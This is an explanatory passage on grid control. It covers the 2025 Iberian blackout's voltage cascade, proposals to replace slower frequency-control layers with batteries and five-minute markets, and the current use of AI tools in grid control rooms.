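Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage rises or falls mostly because of reactive power, which exists only in alternating-current circuits. Motors and transformers need magnetic fields, which take energy from the grid and return it a hundred times a second. This exchange delivers no net energy, but current still flows to carry it. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (MVAr). By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it,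 which raises the voltage.

A long power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* that the amount a line produces depends on its voltage and hardly changes, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. For example, a line that produces 100 MVAr might absorb 120 MVAr at full current, which lowers the voltage. At half that current it would absorb only 30 MVAr and would raise the voltage instead. Lightly loaded grids therefore tend towards high voltage.

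Conventional power stations have a regulator that adjusts the current in the generator's rotor, and so the generator's reactive power, within a few hundred milliseconds. Solar and wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output to grid current and can respond just as fast when in voltage-control mode. Grid companies also install shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power whenever they are connected. In Spain, operators switched these by hand.

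Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning the inverter absorbs reactive power in constant proportion to the plant's output. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate this for a power factor of 0.98, where the proportion is about 0.2. A solar farm producing 100 MW then absorbs 20 MVAr, and at 50 MW it absorbs 10. The inverter doesn't respond to voltage, so if a plant cuts its output while the voltage is high, it absorbs less reactive power and the voltage rises further. Portugal required its renewable plants to help control voltage, Bialek notes, and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18.

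Conventional stations above 30 MW were supposed to respond to voltage, but the rule did not explicitly say how quickly. According to Albustami and Taha, each station calculated its own reactive power setpoint from a formula and had delivered the service if at least 9 of the 12 samples taken in an hour (75%) met the requirement. If the samples were evenly spaced, they were five minutes apart, long enough for the whole collapse to fit between two of them. The panel found that several stations were below 75% that morning, and that falling short had no financial consequence.

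### From the oscillations to the collapse

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice swung back and forth across the grid. The first oscillation lasted about five minutes, and the panel traced it to inverter controls in southern Spain. In the second, which lasted three minutes, the Iberian peninsula swung against eastern Europe. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, reducing exports and reconnecting lines, ten of them at 400 kV by Bialek's count, and the oscillations died away. But less power was now flowing, and it was spread over more lines, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations.

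By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within the normal range. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Here is what followed, from the panel's briefing and Power Magazine's account of the full report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants at fixed power factor reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
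| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz, 727 MW in total, disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect, in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now all disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Albustami and Taha estimate that the first output reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW over the same period, some of it for unknown reasons. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr when their transformer tripped, so losing them raised the voltage more than the entire 500 MW reduction did.

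The voltage on the 400 kV side at Granada was 417.9 kV at that moment, below both the European limit of 420 kV and Spain's own limit of 435 kV. According to Enlit, an energy industry publication, the relay that tripped was on the transformer's other side, which has a nominal voltage of 220 kV. The voltage there depends on the transformer's ratio, which can be adjusted in steps. At the nominal ratio of 400 to 220, or about 1.82, an input of 417.9 kV gives 230 kV, about 4% above nominal. If someone had lowered the ratio to 1.7 to suit an earlier, lower voltage, the output would be 246 kV, or 12% above nominal. In either case, an operator watching the 400 kV side would see a voltage within limits.

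Albustami and Taha estimate whether one trip causes another by dividing the voltage rise it produces at the next relay by that relay's remaining margin. If the result reaches 1, the next relay picks up. Suppose each lost MVAr raises the voltage at neighbouring plants by 0.02 kV, and their relays measure that voltage directly. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so losing them adds 3.3 kV. That is enough for a relay with a 3 kV margin to pick up, but not one with a 6 kV margin. If the first relay's plant then disconnects, and it had also been absorbing 165 MVAr, the total rise reaches 6.6 kV and the second relay picks up too.

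Each relay could disconnect only the plant or transformer it protected, but its indirect effect could extend well beyond that, depending on how close the other relays were to tripping, which nobody was tracking. For an individual plant, disconnecting was a reasonable response to a voltage that could damage its equipment. But the panel found that some relays tripped earlier than the rules allowed, because their thresholds were set below the required values or they had no delay. Spain's wide voltage range made this worse. The grid could run at up to 435 kV for a time, while the rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so even a relay with a legal setting might have no margin.

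### Relays in under a second, reactors in half a minute

For their simulations, Albustami and colleagues assumed these response times:

| Equipment | Time before it acts |
|---|---|
| Overvoltage relay | 0 to 1 second |
| Power-electronic compensator | 0.02 seconds |
| Voltage setpoint of a conventional generator | 0.05 seconds |
| Reactive power setpoint of a solar or wind farm | 0.1 seconds |
| Electronically controlled reactor | 0.15 seconds |
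| Shunt reactor switched by hand | 30 seconds |

A person switching a reactor by hand is at least 30 times slower than the relays in this table. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that responds to voltage automatically could have limited the rise. The severity scale that European grid companies use for incidents wasn't designed for this speed either, since it counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

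The operators had slightly longer than the 38 seconds, because the voltage began to rise at about 12:32:00, 57 seconds before the Granada trip. That was enough time for one 30-second switching operation if they started it promptly. But someone first had to notice the rise and judge that it would continue, when the readings were normal and low voltage had been the problem ten minutes earlier, and then choose which reactor to connect. Manual switching suits the slow changes in voltage that follow demand over a day, and the panel found that connecting reactors helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32.

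Fast equipment would probably have made a large difference. Albustami and colleagues built a model grid with 2,000 nodes that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian cascade. In the model, they cut renewable output by 708 MW at fixed power factor. With relay delays of one second and no corrective action, 17 of 26 plants disconnected within two seconds. An extra 330 MVAr of absorption, held ready at the plants, kept all 26 connected.

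On a smaller test grid, one event immediately pushed a relay over its pickup value. The relay had a delay of 0.16 seconds. When the plants responded within 0.12 seconds, 31 MVAr of extra absorption was enough to prevent the trip. At 0.14 seconds they needed three times as much, and at 0.16 seconds no amount worked. If a plant's relay has no delay, no response can prevent the trip once the voltage exceeds the pickup value. The trip can only be prevented by preparing before the event, such as by adjusting a transformer ratio or lengthening the relay's delay.

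Albustami and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no communication, in which each plant goes to full absorption 0.1 seconds after its own relay picks up. No plant disconnected within 30 seconds on either of the two test grids where they tried it. When the plants waited one second instead, some tripped. The grids were deliberately stressed and had small margins, and the results are sensitive to error. On the 2,000-node grid, when the actions were sized using relay thresholds that were off by half a percent of normal voltage, 402 trips remained across all the simulated events. The models also omit some of the fastest inverter behaviour.

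People could still have had a useful role hours or years earlier. Someone has to decide how much fast reserve to hold and where, which mode the inverters run in, and how long relays must wait before tripping. Spain's fixed-power-factor rule was one such decision. People had plenty of time to make it, but it left operators to control voltage manually, which they couldn't do fast enough at 12:32.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

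The panel found that the relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls worked as designed. But customers absorb reactive power too, and their demand keeps the lines loaded. As Bialek explains, disconnecting them raised the voltage, and more generators tripped. Some of the disconnected districts also had solar panels, so cutting them off removed generation along with demand.

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW. Continental reserves are sized for a 3,000 MW loss, so as far as frequency was concerned, spare generation elsewhere in Europe could have covered it. The difficulty was keeping the peninsula in step with the rest of the continent while its own generators were dropping out. Two connected regions stay in step because a lag in one draws more power from the other, which pulls it back. The generator trips were weakening that pull. It also works only up to a certain angle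 of lag, beyond which a greater lag draws less power.

The panel simulated the event with much higher inertia and found that Spain would still have fallen out of step, although commentators had quickly blamed a lack of inertia. More rotating mass would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the plants were disconnecting because of voltage.

### Who was responsible, and what has changed

The Spanish government and Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, published separate analyses in June 2025 that emphasised different failures. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that the conventional stations paid to control voltage had not absorbed the reactive power they were required to, and that its own reactors had worked correctly but could not replace automatic control. The government also criticised the planning. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says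 Spain*, Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten stations capable of regulating voltage for that day, and the number finally connected was the lowest since the start of the year. Bialek adds that most of them were in the centre and north, while the solar and wind farms were concentrated in the southwest.

These accounts are largely compatible. Having few stations on the system matters more if some underperform, and Red Eléctrica had assumed in its planning that all of them would comply. The regulator also played a part. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for approval to change them.

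The panel's mandate excluded assigning liability, which is up to the Spanish authorities. Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, opened more than sixty cases from April 2026 against Red Eléctrica and the power companies, though many concern earlier breaches unrelated to the blackout. In December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had settled on the first proposed fines. The fines are for minor infringements, which carry a legal maximum of €600,000, and the companies can still contest them.

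The panel recommended that generators use voltage-control mode wherever possible and that grid companies connect shunt reactors automatically. It also recommended that Spain adopt the European limit of 420 kV, that grid operators check the relay settings at power plants, and that emergency plans cover fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. The recommendations are all voluntary.

Spain has acted on some of them. Red Eléctrica's head of operations, Concepción Sánchez, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that 275 renewable plants, with a combined capacity of 13,380 MW, now control voltage, and that none of them could at the time of the blackout. She also said that the conventional stations were now complying very well (El Periódico, *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones la 'operación reforzada' tras el apagón*, 2026).

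Two days after the blackout, Red Eléctrica also began keeping more gas-fired stations running than the market would choose, because they regulate voltage automatically. This practice had cost €783 million by August 2026. The cost is falling, but Sánchez gave no date for ending it. She said that before the blackout, operators checked only that the voltage stayed between 380 and 435 kV. They now also want to limit how quickly it moves within that range, but the national rules don't yet include such a limit.

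## Batteries and five-minute markets that remove layers from frequency control

After the Iberian blackout, Spain began moving voltage control from operators to automatic equipment at power plants. In frequency control, faster equipment raises the question of whether the grid still needs all its layers. Kërçi and colleagues, who include staff of the Irish and Australian grid operators, propose removing secondary and tertiary control, the layers that take over from the governors after about half a minute. Fast primary control would handle imbalances lasting from a tenth of a second to about five minutes, and a market that recalculates each sizeable power station's output every five minutes would handle longer ones.

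### A faster primary layer and a faster market

The proposal depends largely on batteries. A grid battery connects through a converter, a set of electronic switches that can change the battery's output, or turn charging into discharging, in a fraction of a second. In the earlier example of a lost 1,000 MW station, the response had a time constant of 2 seconds and the speed ratio was only 0.2. If the same response had a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the ratio would be 4 and the frequency would settle without overshooting.

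Batteries follow the same droop rule as governors, so they leave a small error in the frequency. Under the proposal, the market, rather than the secondary controller, would remove this error. Australia's main grid has recalculated its dispatch every five minutes since 1998. Owners offer power at various prices, and software accepts the cheapest combination that meets the expected demand without overloading the lines. The last offer needed to meet demand sets the price, and each station receives a new output target.

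If an 800 MW station fails just after a calculation, batteries supply the missing power within seconds. The next calculation leaves out the failed station and gives its share to others. As they raise their output, the frequency recovers and the batteries return to their schedules. Even if that takes ten minutes, the batteries deliver only about 130 MWh, which is little for a fleet of several gigawatts.

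Removing the middle layers widens the gap in speed between the layers that remain. Primary control that responds fully in 10 seconds is 30 times faster than a five-minute market, while Europe's primary reserve is 10 times faster than its automatic secondary reserve. The proposal therefore keeps timescale separation and removes a layer that existed because turbines are slow.

### The evidence from Australia and Ireland

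Before 2020, power stations in Australia could suppress their governors as long as the frequency stayed within 0.15 Hz of 50 Hz, according to an expert report, *Notes on frequency control* (2019). Since then, all stations have had to respond to any deviation above 0.015 Hz. Kërçi and colleagues compare two similar failures at the same power station, a loss of 530 MW in January 2018 and one of 579 MW in January 2025. The frequency took minutes to recover in 2018, but in 2025 it fell less and recovered quickly. They quote a 2025 review by AEMO, which operates the Australian grid and its market, saying that the frequency usually returns to the normal band, within 0.15 Hz of target, 10 to 20 seconds after a large failure. This is faster than the secondary controller's typical cycle, so little deviation is left for that controller to correct.

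Operating conditions differed between the two days, and seven years of new batteries probably contributed too. But GHD's independent *PFCB analysis* (2022) also found that letting stations ignore larger deviations makes frequency control worse and the grid less resilient.

For the future, Kërçi and colleagues calculate what a larger fleet would do. AEMO expects about 20 GW of batteries by the early 2030s. With a droop of 1.7%, a battery changes its output by its full capacity for a deviation of 0.85 Hz. At the edge of the normal band, the deviation beyond the ignored 0.015 Hz is 0.135 Hz, so the response is

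20 GW × 0.135 / 0.85 = 3.2 GW.

Sudden losses in Australia rarely exceed 700 to 800 MW. The batteries add 235 MW for each 0.01 Hz drop in frequency, so they would cover such a loss with frequency just under 0.05 Hz below target. This best case assumes that every battery has room to raise its output. On a summer evening, when many are already discharging at full power to meet the peak, the response could be much smaller.

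A more serious event shows that the market can react quickly to a large loss of generation. At 13:08 on 13 February 2024, the Australian grid lost about 2.7 GW of generation, and the disturbance disconnected about 1 GW of demand in Victoria. The market software recalculated the dispatch at 13:10, and replacement generation began to arrive within five minutes of the failure. The secondary controller was still in service, so the event doesn't test the market without that controller.

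Kërçi and colleagues tested the removal of control layers in a simulation of the Irish grid with 1,479 nodes, 20 conventional generators and 302 wind farms. They disturbed demand for 24 simulated hours with random fluctuations, sudden jumps and steep ramps in the morning, at noon and in the evening.

| Controllers in the simulation | Standard deviation of frequency | Time more than 0.2 Hz off target |
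|---|---|---|
| Conventional generators and secondary control | 0.177 Hz | 12.25% |
| The same, plus primary control by wind farms | 0.116 Hz | 8.64% |
| Wind farms' primary control, no secondary control | 0.118 Hz | 9.12% |
| All power through converters, no secondary control | 0.086 Hz | 3.82% |

Primary control by wind farms cuts the time frequency spends outside the limit by about 52 minutes a day. Removing secondary control then adds back only about 7 minutes. The disturbances are so rough that all four results would be unacceptable on a real grid, so only the differences between them are informative. None of the four scenarios includes the five-minute market, so the simulation doesn't test how well it would replace secondary control.

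Great Britain and Ireland already run their grids without an automatic secondary controller. Both exchange power with their neighbours only over direct-current links, so neither has to keep alternating-current flows across a border to a schedule.

### The hierarchy inside the converter

Kërçi and colleagues qualify their own argument by noting that frequency control remains hierarchical, but the hierarchy moves into the converters and becomes about a hundred times faster. A converter has three control loops. The inner loop typically regulates the current, the outer loop sets the inner loop's target, and a third loop above both responds to the grid's frequency or voltage. Each loop is about ten times faster than the one above it, because the converter could otherwise become unstable.

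The manufacturer, rather than the grid operator, normally tunes these inner loops. A fault in them is visible on the grid only through its effects, as with the first oscillation before the Iberian blackout.

### A price can act as a setpoint

The five-minute market gives each station a setpoint in megawatts, but a price alone can have nearly the same effect. Suppose station A's next megawatt-hour costs €40 plus €0.10 for each megawatt it already produces, and station B's costs €40 plus €0.20 per megawatt. At a price of €60, A earns the most by producing 200 MW and B by producing 100 MW. At €62 they produce 220 MW and 110 MW. An operator who needs 30 MW more can therefore raise the price by €2 and let each owner decide how much to produce.

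The operator still has to know how strongly the stations respond together, which here is 15 MW per euro. If a third station like A starts following the price without the operator's knowledge, the same €2 brings 50 MW instead of 30 MW. In the terms of the tank example, the gain of the loop has risen. Where owners submit offers, the operator can work out the response from the offers before setting the price. The risk comes from customers who react to the price without submitting offers.

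*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses a grid where consumers pay the wholesale price and adjust their use to it. In the simplest version, the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of supplying that amount. A high price cuts demand, so the operator sets a low price for the next interval. Demand then rises, and the following price is high again.

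These swings die out if the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%) is smaller than the elasticity of supply (the percentage by which supply rises). Each price error is roughly the previous one multiplied by the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity, in the opposite direction. If demand falls by 0.1% and supply rises by 0.2%, the ratio is 0.5, so a price that starts 8% too high is about 4% too low in the next interval and 2% too high in the one after. If the demand response grows to 0.25%, the ratio is 1.25, and the errors grow from 8% to 10% to 12.5%.

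Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the ratio stays below 1 at every price. They also show that the upper bound on volatility grows with 1/(1 - ratio), so it is five times as high at 0.9 as at 0.5. Home batteries raise the ratio because they let people respond to prices with little inconvenience. In the simulations, better forecasts based on several past intervals could not stabilise the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05. The model leaves out the limits of lines and generators. If only a small share of consumers were on such prices, they would do little harm.

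The ratio doesn't depend on the interval length, so a faster market of this kind would oscillate faster, with the same growth at each step. A slower outer loop can avoid this problem if it learns from what the inner loop had to do. *A multiplex, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (Strenge, Schultz and colleagues, 2020) models a small grid where every node has its own fast frequency control. A learning program schedules cheaper power in hourly blocks. It measures how much power the fast control supplied in each hour and adjusts the schedule for the same hour the next day.

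When nodes shared this information with each other, performance did not improve. The frequency already couples the nodes, so each node's own record was enough to learn the grid's daily pattern. The model is conceptual and its demand is synthetic, but it is a good example of an outer loop that works from a summary of what the inner loop did, as one would expect from Simon's account of layered systems.

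### Merging dispatch with frequency control

Some researchers want to remove the separation altogether. The usual secondary controller restores the frequency but leaves finding the cheapest way to do so to economic dispatch, which runs outside that loop. *Optimal frequency regulation in nonlinear power networks including turbine-governor dynamics* (2015) calls for merging the two because renewable power is volatile. In *Frequency-driven market mechanisms for optimal dispatch in power networks* (2018), competing generators continuously adjust their bids, using the frequency as a feedback signal. The paper proves that the bids converge to the cheapest dispatch and the frequency to its target, but the proof leaves out generator and line limits.

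Liu and Dvorkin (2026), in *Online Electricity Pricing from Frequency Measurements*, go as far as to let each generator calculate the price itself. In a simple market model, the price rises in proportion to the power shortage. The frequency reveals the same shortage, so a generator can work out the price from its own frequency meter. If w is the deviation from the target frequency, M the grid's inertia and D its damping (the tendency of demand to fall with frequency), then

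price = day-ahead price - M w - D × (sum of w over time) - (rate of change of w) / D.

When the frequency is low, w is negative and the price rises, so generators produce more. A standard industrial controller sets the price, using terms for the present error, the accumulated error and the trend.

In Liu and Dvorkin's simulation, five generators serve 200 MW of demand, which suddenly falls by 30 MW. Some minutes later, a generator fails. The frequency returns to its target both times. The generators often lose money when paid ordinary five-minute prices for this frequency response, but never do under the new price. They prove that any generator that can run down to zero output will never lose money under the new price.

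The model has no power lines and gives every generator the same frequency reading. Real meters differ slightly, and governors use droop to avoid the problems this causes. Each generator in the model adds up its own error over time, so if two meters disagreed by a fixed amount, the generators' prices would drift apart. Strenge and colleagues avoid this in their fast controllers by letting the accumulated error fade, which leaves a small permanent deviation.

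A market that runs at the speed of the grid also depends on how participants bid. You, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Stability, Economic Efficiency and Incentive Compatibility of Electricity Market Dynamics*, studied a market that clears in less than a minute. If participants update their bids in a way that is aligned with the planner's goal, the system settles at the cheapest dispatch and the right frequency. In one of their examples, bidding that is rational for each participant still makes the combined system unstable. Adding a term to the pricing rule restores stability. Their proofs assume that every participant takes the price as given, but batteries in Australia don't always do so.

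### Software that bids for batteries

A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, so its owner must constantly judge whether the stored energy will be worth more later. In Australia, owners can revise their offers in the energy and frequency reserve markets for each five-minute interval, across ten price bands. Most leave this to software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes how an owner sets goals and constraints, such as an appetite for risk, and the program calculates and submits the offers. Eschenbaum thinks it likely that owners rarely override them. The owner acts as the outer loop but gives the program a much looser instruction than a setpoint.

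Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Eschenbaum tested whether batteries with different owners compete when they share a provider. He estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth. He then looked for intervals in which a battery had offered capacity above the market price, lowered those offers in a simulation of the market, and calculated who would have gained or lost.

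In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales when those sales would have reduced the profit of other owners' batteries on the same software. The estimates fit a program that weighs those owners' profits nearly as heavily as its own client's. The effect appeared only when a software provider ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups from batteries with different providers, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The test can't show whether anyone designed the software to behave this way.

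He puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other offers stay the same. That is modest for a national market, though the battery fleet is growing quickly. He found no such behaviour in the markets for frequency reserves. But dropping two layers, as proposed, would leave more of the balancing to the energy market, so market power there would matter more, and a regulator who counts owners would miss it.

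### Forecast errors, border flows and trading boundaries

Shared software caused a more direct problem in the third quarter of 2025. The forecasts that one company supplied to several Australian wind and solar plants were wrong by about 1.8 GW, and the frequency stayed above the normal band for more than five minutes although no equipment had failed. The problem ended when the provider noticed the error and suppressed its forecasts, so the market used AEMO's instead. Kërçi and colleagues regard such events as rare and manageable. Still, a market that uses the same wrong forecast in its next calculation repeats the error, whereas a secondary controller responds to the measured frequency, whatever caused the deviation. Australia's secondary controller was in service that day but did not keep the frequency within the band.

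Secondary controllers in continental Europe keep power flows across borders on schedule, a job that is harder to leave to the market there than in Australia. If an 800 MW station fails and 70% of the responding batteries are in a neighbouring country, 560 MW of unplanned power crosses the border until the next market calculation. Kërçi and colleagues argue that five-minute dispatch can correct such flows, as it does in Australia, which runs as a single control area. Europe would need a common dispatch that accounts for line limits, but its present markets mostly leave owners to schedule their own plants.

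Some control researchers would also give up the border schedules. *Multi-Level Power-Imbalance Allocation Control for Secondary Frequency Control of Power Systems* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) drops them because a system in which each area corrects only its own imbalance can't achieve the lowest-cost response overall. The saving may not be worthwhile for a grid company that has sold a line's capacity to someone else.

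The market also creates disturbances. Suppose demand climbs steadily by 1,200 MW over an hour and stations follow hourly schedules set at the hour's average demand. They produce 600 MW too much at the start of the hour and 600 MW too little at the end, then all jump to the next level at once. With 15-minute blocks the error is 150 MW, and with five-minute blocks it is 50 MW. Continental Europe's frequency swings noticeably at the boundaries between blocks. Australia smooths the steps by feeding the market's results gradually through its secondary control system. If that system were removed, the steps would have to be smoothed another way.

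### What the operator gains and loses

An operator with fewer layers has fewer reserve products to buy. It also has no central controller that would affect every station following it if it failed or an attacker took it over.

The burden shifts to the power stations, as generators' valves work harder and wind farms give up some output. The Australian Energy Council's *Paying for primary frequency response* calls the Australian obligation "frankly oppressive", and the industry wanted payment for the service. Since 8 June 2025, a scheme has charged participants who disturb the frequency and paid the money to those who help stabilise it, according to Energy-Storage.news' *AEMO launches new Frequency Performance Payments reform for Australia’s NEM*.

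The operator loses the ability to freeze or take over one central controller when its measurements look wrong. The first response now comes from thousands of devices that nobody commands individually, and an operator can only change their settings. Irish operators can do this in real time, telling wind and solar plants either to respond to frequency deviations as small as 0.015 Hz or to ignore any under 0.2 Hz. They recently chose the narrow setting because some large electricity users disconnect during faults, which leaves too much power on the grid. This setting works like a mode in the sense of the first section, and a wrong choice would affect every plant that follows it.

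The operator influences the market mainly by setting limits. AEMC's *ESS & system security* (2025), a presentation by Australia's energy rule-maker, describes how AEMO keeps the grid secure by constraining dispatch, for example to keep lines within their thermal limits. On 13 February 2024, the software's next calculation came two minutes after the failure, so people had almost no time to reconsider those constraints. An operator who expects the batteries' response to overload a line has to lower the line's limit beforehand, so that the market leaves enough spare capacity on it.

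## AI tools in grid control rooms

An operator who lowers a line's limit in advance has to know which failures could overload it. As of late 2026, most machine learning in grid operation helps with this kind of preparation. Software forecasts demand, searches for dangerous combinations of failures and suggests responses, and people decide whether to act on the results. The governors, relays and secondary controllers that respond within seconds still follow fixed rules.

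### Forecasts, inspections and buildings

ERCOT runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's demand. Its 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describes two tools in use. One forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other flags unusual spikes in market prices and unusual price gaps between places. Neither tool controls a power station, but a forecast can still affect the grid, as the 1.8 GW forecasting error in Australia did when the market acted on it.

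Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to repair first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). New York State Electric & Gas surveys more than 45,000 miles of overhead line with drones, vehicles and image analysis. The company KYRO AI claims that surveys that took weeks now take hours, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Data Centre Boom Puts Pressure on Power Grids, AI Offers Solutions*. Planners still have to schedule the repairs. They treat a line that is out for repair as one that has already failed, so they can't take out its neighbour in the same week if the grid needs one of the two.

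Some AI outside the control room acts without a grid operator's approval. The research organisation RAND modelled the effects of several such tools during a bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Software that moved consumption to cheaper hours improved reserves but barely changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. One building can cut demand by no more than it consumes, but the effects of a fault in software shared by many buildings would add up.

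### Screening failures and ranking responses

To check whether a grid would survive a particular failure, engineers run a power-flow calculation, which works out how power would redistribute over the remaining lines. If a grid has 1,000 lines and each calculation takes a hundredth of a second, checking the failure of each line on its own takes 10 seconds. Checking all 499,500 possible pairs of failures takes 83 minutes, and checking those pairs under 1,000 combinations of weather and demand takes 58 days.

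Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a US Energy Department summit in July 2026 that there can be billions of plausible scenarios and that operators evaluate only a handful, the trade magazine POWER reports. His teams train models on voltages, power flows and frequencies to estimate the result of each case without solving it from scratch. He claims the models are up to a thousand times faster, which would cut the 58 days to 83 minutes. The estimates are approximate, so a cautious design would use the model to pick out the worst cases and check those with the conventional calculation. A false alarm would then add a hundredth of a second of computing, but nobody would check a dangerous case that the model rated safe.

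The department announced 278 research projects at that summit under the Genesis Mission programme, and several concern grid operation. The project closest to control-room work comes from Siemens Energy, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission. It concerns topology control, or relieving overloaded lines by switching parts of the grid in or out.

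Switching off a line can relieve an overload because power divides among all available routes. Suppose 240 MW flows from A to C, partly on a direct line and partly on a route through B with twice the electrical resistance to flow. The direct line carries 160 MW and the route through B carries 80 MW. If the line from A to B can carry only 60 MW, it is overloaded. If the direct line can carry 250 MW, switching off the line from A to B moves all 240 MW onto the direct line and clears the overload. But C then loses its whole supply if the direct line fails.

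Siemens Energy's tool would generate switching options and rank them by risk, technical constraints and operator preferences. An operator would review every recommendation before anyone acted on it. The first phase should produce an open-source prototype, which the team will test against conventional power-flow methods. Nearly all the department's awards are for first phases. The awards also fund work by the Electric Power Research Institute on AI agents for local distribution grids and university projects on attacks against AI that grid companies use.

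Language models are entering grid control rooms as assistants to operators. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, divides an operator's work into steps: monitoring, alarms, recognising a similar past case, simulating a response and issuing instructions. The laboratory intends its chatbot, eGridGPT, to take in large amounts of grid information quickly and be trustworthy enough to help with these steps. California's grid operator is experimenting with a system called Genie that examines real-time data for early signs of trouble, according to Asianet Newsable.

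Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is testing AI tools from Amazon Web Services in its research control room. According to AZoM, a science news site, the scenarios include power shutoffs during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. Language models can invent facts, so the researchers are looking at systems that combine a learned model with explicit knowledge of physics. The tools would sort information for the operator, who makes the decision.

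### Studies that expire before they are finished

Before a data centre connects to the grid, engineers study whether the lines can carry its power. ERCOT has studied each applicant separately, and other applicants have often made a study obsolete by the time it was finished. KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026) quotes ERCOT's Jeff Billo on this "study doom loop". If new requests affecting the same lines arrived at random, once every three months on average, a six-month study would have a 14% chance of still being valid when it ended, and a one-week study would have a 93% chance.

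ERCOT's remedy is to study applicants in batches. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for this planning. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, and the utility Duke Energy have successfully used AI to streamline parts of the process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*.

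The most detailed figures come from *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026), an article in the business section of the Los Angeles Times. An engineer at Southern California Edison spends about six hours on each customer's connection request, but customers wait 30 to 35 days because of the queue. In a demonstration on one part of the utility's network, ThinkLabs' system produced recommendations and an engineering report in under 90 seconds. If an engineer then takes an hour to check each report, the utility can handle about six times as many requests as before. To get closer to the 240-fold increase that the system's speed alone would allow, a manager would have to shorten the check.

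Mistakes at this layer happen slowly but can last for decades, because a data centre stays where it is built. Operators who inherit a bad connection decision can only work around it, for example by ordering the data centre to cut its consumption.

| Tool | Status in late 2026 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and demand forecasts | in use | forecasts |
| ERCOT's price-anomaly detector | in use | alerts |
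| New York line surveys | in use | equipment likely to fail |
| PJM and Duke Energy connection tools | in use for parts of the process | faster handling of requests |
| ThinkLabs at Southern California Edison | demonstrated on one part of the network | study reports and recommendations |
| Genie in California | experiment | warnings |
| PNNL and Amazon Web Services | laboratory testing | sorted information and advice |
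| Siemens Energy's switching tool | prototype announced | ranked switching options |
| ERCOT and MIT | joint work under way | help with connection planning |

### Why the fast layers keep fixed rules

Small neural networks are fast enough for the fast layers, since they can compute an output in under a millisecond. Language models are much slower. In the Iberian blackout, eight seconds passed between the disconnections near Badajoz and the loss of the last link to France. A language model that needed five seconds to write its advice would have left an operator three seconds to read it and act.

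A governor's response is also easy to predict. A 500 MW generator with 5% droop adds 200 MW for each hertz the frequency falls, so an engineer can calculate its response to any reading beforehand. A language model usually chooses its words by sampling from probabilities, so the same readings can lead to different advice. ERCOT's paper gives this as one reason why language models are not reliable enough for critical applications. A column in the trade publication RTO Insider warns against "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism."

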